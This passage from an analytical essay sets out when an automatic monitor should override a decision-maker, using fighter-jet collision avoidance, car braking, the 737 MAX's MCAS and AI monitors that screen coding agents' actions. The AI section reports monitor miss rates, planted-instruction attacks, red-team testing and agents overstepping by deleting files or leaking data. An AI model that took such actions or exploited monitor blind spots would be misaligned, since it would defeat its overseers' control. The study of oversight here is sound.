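If the two errors are equally bad, the monitor should intervene when *p* is above 0.5. If overriding a sound decision is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.75, and if a miss is three times as bad, it falls to 0.25. Nora's and Tom's errors each killed one man, so only a moral judgement could make *B* differ from *M*. For a real monitor, *B* and *M* also include injuries, delays and the annoyance that leads people to switch it off.

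The rule assumes that overriding a wrong decision always prevents the harm. If it does so only with probability *s*, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *s* × *M*). When *B* and *M* are equal and *s* is one-half, the monitor should override only when *p* is above two-thirds.

Most needless overrides hurt nobody, but there is no way to tell in advance which ones will, so *B* must be an average over all of them. Suppose every miss kills someone, and so does one in 1,000 needless overrides. *B* is then a thousandth of *M*, and the threshold is about 0.1 percent. A designer who counted a death caused by overriding three times as heavily would raise it only to about 0.3 percent. In a case like this, the moral dispute about doing and allowing affects the threshold far less than the share of needless overrides that injure anyone.

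### When wrong decisions are rare

Suppose a primary decision-maker makes a million decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A monitor with a 1 percent miss rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate sounds excellent, and this is what it does:

| | The monitor overrides | The monitor does not override |
|---|---|---|
| **999,900 sound decisions** | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| **100 wrong decisions** | 99 | 1 |

The monitor catches 99 errors and misses one, but it also makes 9,999 needless overrides, so only about one override in 102 is right. Whether the monitor is worth having depends on *B*. If one needless override in 1,000 is fatal, the overrides kill about ten people and save 99, again supposing that every uncorrected error kills someone. If one in 50 is fatal, they kill about 200, and the monitor does more harm than good.

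The same monitor's interventions would be right much more often with a worse driver. If 10,000 of the million decisions were wrong, it would catch 9,900 errors and make 9,900 needless overrides, so half its interventions would be right. To match that share with the good driver, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000. Better drivers need monitors with lower false alarm rates, which is one reason engineers work so hard to reduce false alarms.

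### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground, then returns control to the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) lists three requirements for the system in order of precedence: it must not cause an accident, it must not stop the pilot carrying out the mission, and it must prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or interfere with the mission, the system goes inactive.

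The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain ahead, and if the path touches the terrain, it performs the manoeuvre. So it acts when even a hard pull-up would only just clear the ground.

To find out how late an automatic recovery should start, the developers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the resulting margin a "nuisance budget". It runs from the moment a pilot would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance to the last moment a recovery would still work. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before that margin began. A pilot who hasn't has probably blacked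 out or lost track of which way is up, and *p* is close to 1.

The system can wait that long only because it takes control itself. Earlier systems warned the pilot instead, so they had to sound early enough for the pilot to react. Griffin and colleagues say this often caused so many nuisance warnings that pilots learned to ignore them. Automatic control let the engineers build a system that intervenes less often and on better evidence, even though taking control sounds more intrusive than giving a warning.

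The system has a good record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That is about 16 recoveries per flight, so the test pilots must have been triggering them deliberately, and the figure measures reliability more than false alarms. These figures show the system's benefits, but none of them covers needless recoveries in ordinary service.

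Taken literally, the ranking of requirements gives bad interventions infinite weight, since no number of prevented crashes could justify causing one. But the ranking makes practical sense even if a bad intervention is not a worse wrong than a missed one, because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98 percent of crashes and 5 percent of pilots disable it, while a version that intervenes more readily would prevent 99.5 percent and half of them disable it. The first prevents about 93 percent of crashes overall and the second about 50 percent. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building such systems for small aircraft, ranks non-interference second because pilots may disable a system that interferes too often, and adds that repeated needless recoveries could themselves disorient a pilot.

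Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also worry that a pilot who is sure the aircraft will save him may fly more recklessly.

The pilot also bears the risk of both errors, as the lone man on the road did in the case of Nora and Tom. He presumably wants the best chance of coming home, and a system he'd leave switched on gives him that.

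### Automatic emergency braking

A car's automatic braking system usually has to act on less clear evidence than a fighter jet's monitor does. Drivers often brake late on purpose, pedestrians change direction, and a car that stops suddenly without need may be hit from behind.

In May 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on almost all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars must be able to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' trade group sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule.

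NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule limits needless braking as well as missed hazards (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). In one test, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those used to cover road trenches. In another, it passes between two parked cars. The system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking in either test, roughly a quarter of a full emergency stop.

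These tests can catch a crude fault, but they can't establish a false alarm rate. If a car passed the steel plate 300 times without braking, that would show with 95 percent confidence only that it brakes wrongly less than about once in 100 passes. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 for steel plates alone would take about 30,000 passes without a false alarm.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, though some outlets described the change as settled. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* adds that the proposal would also set out how to check that a system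 can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver.

NHTSA's main evidence for the delay is its preliminary tests of 2025 models, which did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. A manufacturer could reduce these misses by letting its cars brake on weaker evidence, but the cars would then brake more often when there was no need. Meeting both halves of the rule requires better sensors and software, which takes longer than changing a threshold.

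Truck drivers have complained mostly about the opposite error, needless braking. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an inquiry into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle present, in some cases stopping in a travel lane. The inquiry was still open in late 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes how needless braking on a snowy Michigan highway made Carrie Moore's truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. NHTSA has also investigated cars for the same fault, including some Hondas from 2022.

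Eighteen complaints aren't enough to calculate a false alarm rate, because nobody has counted the trucks' uneventful miles or the drivers who didn't complain. But the truckers have a sound point about *B*. A needless stop by an 80,000-pound truck is likely to do more damage than one by a car, so a truck's system should require stronger evidence before braking, unless the damage from failing to brake is greater by at least the same proportion. It may well be, since a heavy truck also does far more damage than a car when it hits a line of stationary cars.

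### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a flight-control program on Boeing's 737 MAX, shows what happens when a monitor's estimate of *p* is badly wrong. The aircraft's large engines tended to raise the nose further when it was already high, so MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a falsely high reading. The pilots were trying to climb, which was the right decision. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. On the Lion Air flight it did this more than 20 times. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS's bad interventions contributed to both crashes, and mistakes in maintenance and by the crew also contributed to the Lion Air crash.

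The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Suppose the nose is really too high on one flight in a million, and a sensor falsely shows it too high on one flight in 100,000. Ten of every 11 high readings from one sensor will then be false, so the pilots were probably right whenever MCAS overrode them. If the program acts only when both sensors agree, and they fail independently, both will give a false high reading on one flight in ten billion, and only about one in 10,000 double high readings will be false. The choice of threshold matters little compared with requiring both sensors to agree.

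MCAS made things worse by pushing repeatedly. Each push relied on the same faulty reading, so there was no more evidence for the twentieth than for the first. Each time the pilots corrected a push, there was more reason to think they had information the program lacked. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, pushes only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

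The designers of Auto GCAS planned for a faulty sensor by having the system check its own components and not intervene if it can't confirm that they are working. The system also shows the pilot two arrowheads that move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches. By contrast, most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

### Monitors that check AI agents

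Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. An agent can delete the wrong files or publish private data, so many agents ask permission before a risky step, which makes the user an overseer. But users approve 97 percent of requests from Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Developers have therefore started to give the job to a second AI model, which checks each risky action before it runs.

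Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor with two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to err towards blocking. The second reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged, and clears most of it. OpenAI's monitor for its agent, Codex, reviews only actions that would take the agent outside a restricted area of the computer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the restricted area. The monitor reviews the other 720 and blocks seven. In four cases the agent then finds a safer way to continue, and in three it stops to ask the user.

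| Monitor | Test | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage only | 10,000 real actions; 52 real actions that overstepped | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Anthropic, both stages | The same | 0.4% | 17% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | – | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Real actions that users had approved; synthetic actions that overstepped | About 0.9% | 9.7% |
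| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic attacks using planted instructions | – | 0.7% |

The companies measured these rates themselves, on different actions, so the rows don't show whose monitor is better. OpenAI's false alarm rate includes every rejection of something a user had approved, although some of those rejections may have been right. Anthropic's 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

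Anthropic's second stage reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions, and the ratio between the two depends on how often agents do something dangerous. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in a million actions the first stage alone would miss 66 dangerous ones and needlessly block about 85,000 sound ones. Adding the second stage would raise the misses to 170 and cut the needless blocks to about 4,000. That is roughly 780 fewer needless blocks for each extra miss, so on these assumptions the second stage is worth having only if an average miss does less harm than that many needless blocks.

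After a needless block, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it learns why the action was blocked and looks for another way. Deleting a company's live database would do far more harm than 780 retries, while overwriting a scratch file would do less harm than one. Anthropic therefore says that the monitor is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. But a monitor that blocked more actions might protect fewer people in practice, because more users would turn it off, as pilots would with an Auto GCAS that intervened more readily. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks switched off.

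Careful human review may also be rarer than people think. In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89 percent. The testers rejected about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This resembles the complacency that investigators described in the Tempe safety driver, and it suggests that many people who oversee agents fail, almost by default, to intervene when they should.

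The comparison is biased toward the monitor in two ways. Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for this test, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The testers were also working in a practice environment and not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the monitor. Users chose which kind of session to run, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

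Miss rates also depend heavily on which cases the testers choose. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic's monitor missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8 percent of those that didn't. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, attacked the monitor with synthetic cases in 2026, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the monitor. Neither test measures the miss rate in ordinary work, which contains fewer hard cases.

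Some developers apply the threshold rule explicitly. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study of AI reviewers that accept or reject proposed changes to software. In one design, ordinary code made the final choice instead of the language model, using a threshold derived from the weight given to each kind of error. When the two errors counted equally, the reviewers accepted between 58 and 68 percent of the changes. When accepting a bad change counted ten times as much as rejecting a good one, every version rejected everything, which made the reviewers useless even though the rule was working correctly. At that ratio, a reviewer should accept a change only if the chance that it is bad is below one in 11, and these reviewers could not distinguish good changes from bad ones well enough to meet that standard.

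A company can avoid needless blocks by checking actions after they happen. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran such a monitor on tens of millions of coding sessions by its own agents over five months, and it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. A false alarm from this type of monitor wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't stop any work. However, the monitor can only detect the first harm, not prevent it.

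### Omission bias in language models

A language model that acts as a monitor might favour inaction for reasons its designers never intended. In 2025 the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with representative samples of Americans on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice changed when the researchers reworded a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

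The leaning towards "no" could affect which errors a monitor makes. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor answers "yes" to block an action and "no" to allow it, so a bias towards "no" would produce misses. If the question were whether to allow the action, the same bias would produce false alarms. Developers can test for the bias by asking the question both ways.

The direction of any omission bias is harder to predict, because the action doesn't run unless the monitor approves it. Blocking could seem like inaction, since it leaves things as they are, or like intervention, since it stops the agent. The same ambiguity arose with the drone pilot who cancelled a strike. The experiments also used models from 2024 and earlier, and asked them for moral advice rather than whether to allow a computer command. The results are a reason to check newer monitors for the bias, but they don't show how strong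 it is in those monitors.

### Whether blame rewards passive machines

Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, suggests that manufacturers may make machine overseers more passive in order to avoid blame. People blame a machine heavily for wrongly overriding a human driver, but much less when both have erred. A maker that worried only about its reputation would therefore prefer a missed intervention to a bad one. (Kahl at one point reports that people blamed the machine more in both kinds of crash, which reverses what Awad and Levine found for missed interventions, but his argument relies on the correct version.)

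The blame ratings from the shared-control experiments give a rough idea of how strong this incentive is. In the first study, a machine overseeing a human was rated about 84 after a bad intervention and 53 after a missed one. A maker that used those ratings for *B* and *M* would set the machine to intervene when *p* exceeded 0.61, instead of 0.5. The second study's ratings give almost the same threshold. So blame alone would make the machine only somewhat more passive.

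The incentive would be stronger if people often failed to consider the machine. When an automatic brake doesn't engage and a driver hits someone, people may focus on the driver and not ask whether the brake should have engaged. If people considered the machine's part in only one missed intervention in five, its average blame for a miss would fall to about 11, and the threshold would rise to 0.89.

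Awad and Levine note that before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people inside their cars, because courts blamed the crash on a driver. Carmakers redesigned their cars to protect occupants only after the law required it. Awad and Levine expect juries to put too little pressure on the makers of shared-control cars as well, and suggest federal safety standards instead. The braking rule is one such standard, and its performance tests leave a manufacturer little to gain from a brake that rarely acts.

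They also expect the public to overreact to the first crashes in which a machine wrongly overrides a human driver. The response to the 737 MAX crashes partly fits that prediction. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. But two crashes from the same cause within five months justified alarm, so it is hard to call the response an overreaction.

Neither paper identifies a manufacturer that made its machine more passive to escape blame, and passive designs have other explanations. Uber delayed its test car's emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and the Air Force designed Auto GCAS to intervene sparingly so that pilots would leave it switched on. Some evidence also counts against the blame explanation. Tesla's 2026 software intervenes more than its predecessors, and a jury has imposed $200 million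 in punitive damages on the company over a crash that its system failed to prevent.

Passive machines may also be what people want. Kahl describes an experiment by Meder and colleagues in which a car has a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian if it brakes in its lane. Swerving would spare the pedestrian but might hit a bystander. Even when both risks were 50 percent, the 872 participants tended to prefer staying in the lane, and they held self-driving cars to this more strictly than human drivers. The bystander had nothing to gain from a swerve, so the preference fits the moral case for more caution about overrides that would endanger someone else. A manufacturer that followed this preference might gain in reputation, but it would also be respecting its customers' view of the risks.

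### Whether designers do harm or allow it

An engineer sets a threshold once, long before any crash. With a lower threshold, the machine will wrongly override more people, and some of them will kill or be killed as a result. With a higher one, it will let more errors through, and some of those will also be fatal. Both groups of deaths depend on the same choice. One could therefore argue that the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't apply to designers, because they act whichever threshold they choose, and that they should simply choose the one that leads to the fewest deaths.

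But a single act can cause some harms and fail to prevent others. Suppose a health agency approves a vaccine that kills five people and fails to protect fifty. The five would have lived without the vaccine, but the fifty would have caught the disease anyway. The victims of an automatic brake fall into the same two groups. Kamm asks what each victim would have had without the agent's help, so it doesn't matter that the designer acted only once. Woollard could say that the brake's needless stop intrudes on a person's body, while its failure to stop only leaves a person without a protection.

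The timing of the decision supports the designer's argument better than the number of acts does. When an engineer sets the threshold, nobody knows who will be in which group. Suppose that for every million road users, one setting would lead to 2 deaths from needless braking and 10 from misses, while a more active setting would lead to 5 from needless braking and 4 from misses. The more active setting causes three more deaths by braking, but it lowers everyone's risk of death from 12 in a million to 9 in a million. Each road user has reason to prefer it, just as the lone man on the road would have wanted Nora to choose whatever gave him the better chance.

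That reasoning fails when the two risks fall on different people. If the brake mainly protects pedestrians, and its needless stops mainly kill motorcyclists riding behind, the designer can't tell the motorcyclists that the setting is for their own good. The designer then has some reason to give their deaths extra weight, or at least to find out who bears each risk before adding up the totals.

It also matters who supplied the primary decision-maker. A company that makes only brakes protects people from errors by human drivers, who would be on the road anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI supply both the agent and the monitor. If the monitor lets the agent delete a customer's files, the company's own product deleted them, so the company can hardly call itself a bystander who failed to help. The same is true of a firm that sells a self-driving car with a built-in safety check. For these companies the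 two errors are much closer morally, since both begin with something they put into use. Unlike a brake maker, they can also reduce both errors at once by improving the primary decision-maker. If an agent attempts half as many dangerous actions, its monitor has half as many to miss, with no increase in false alarms.
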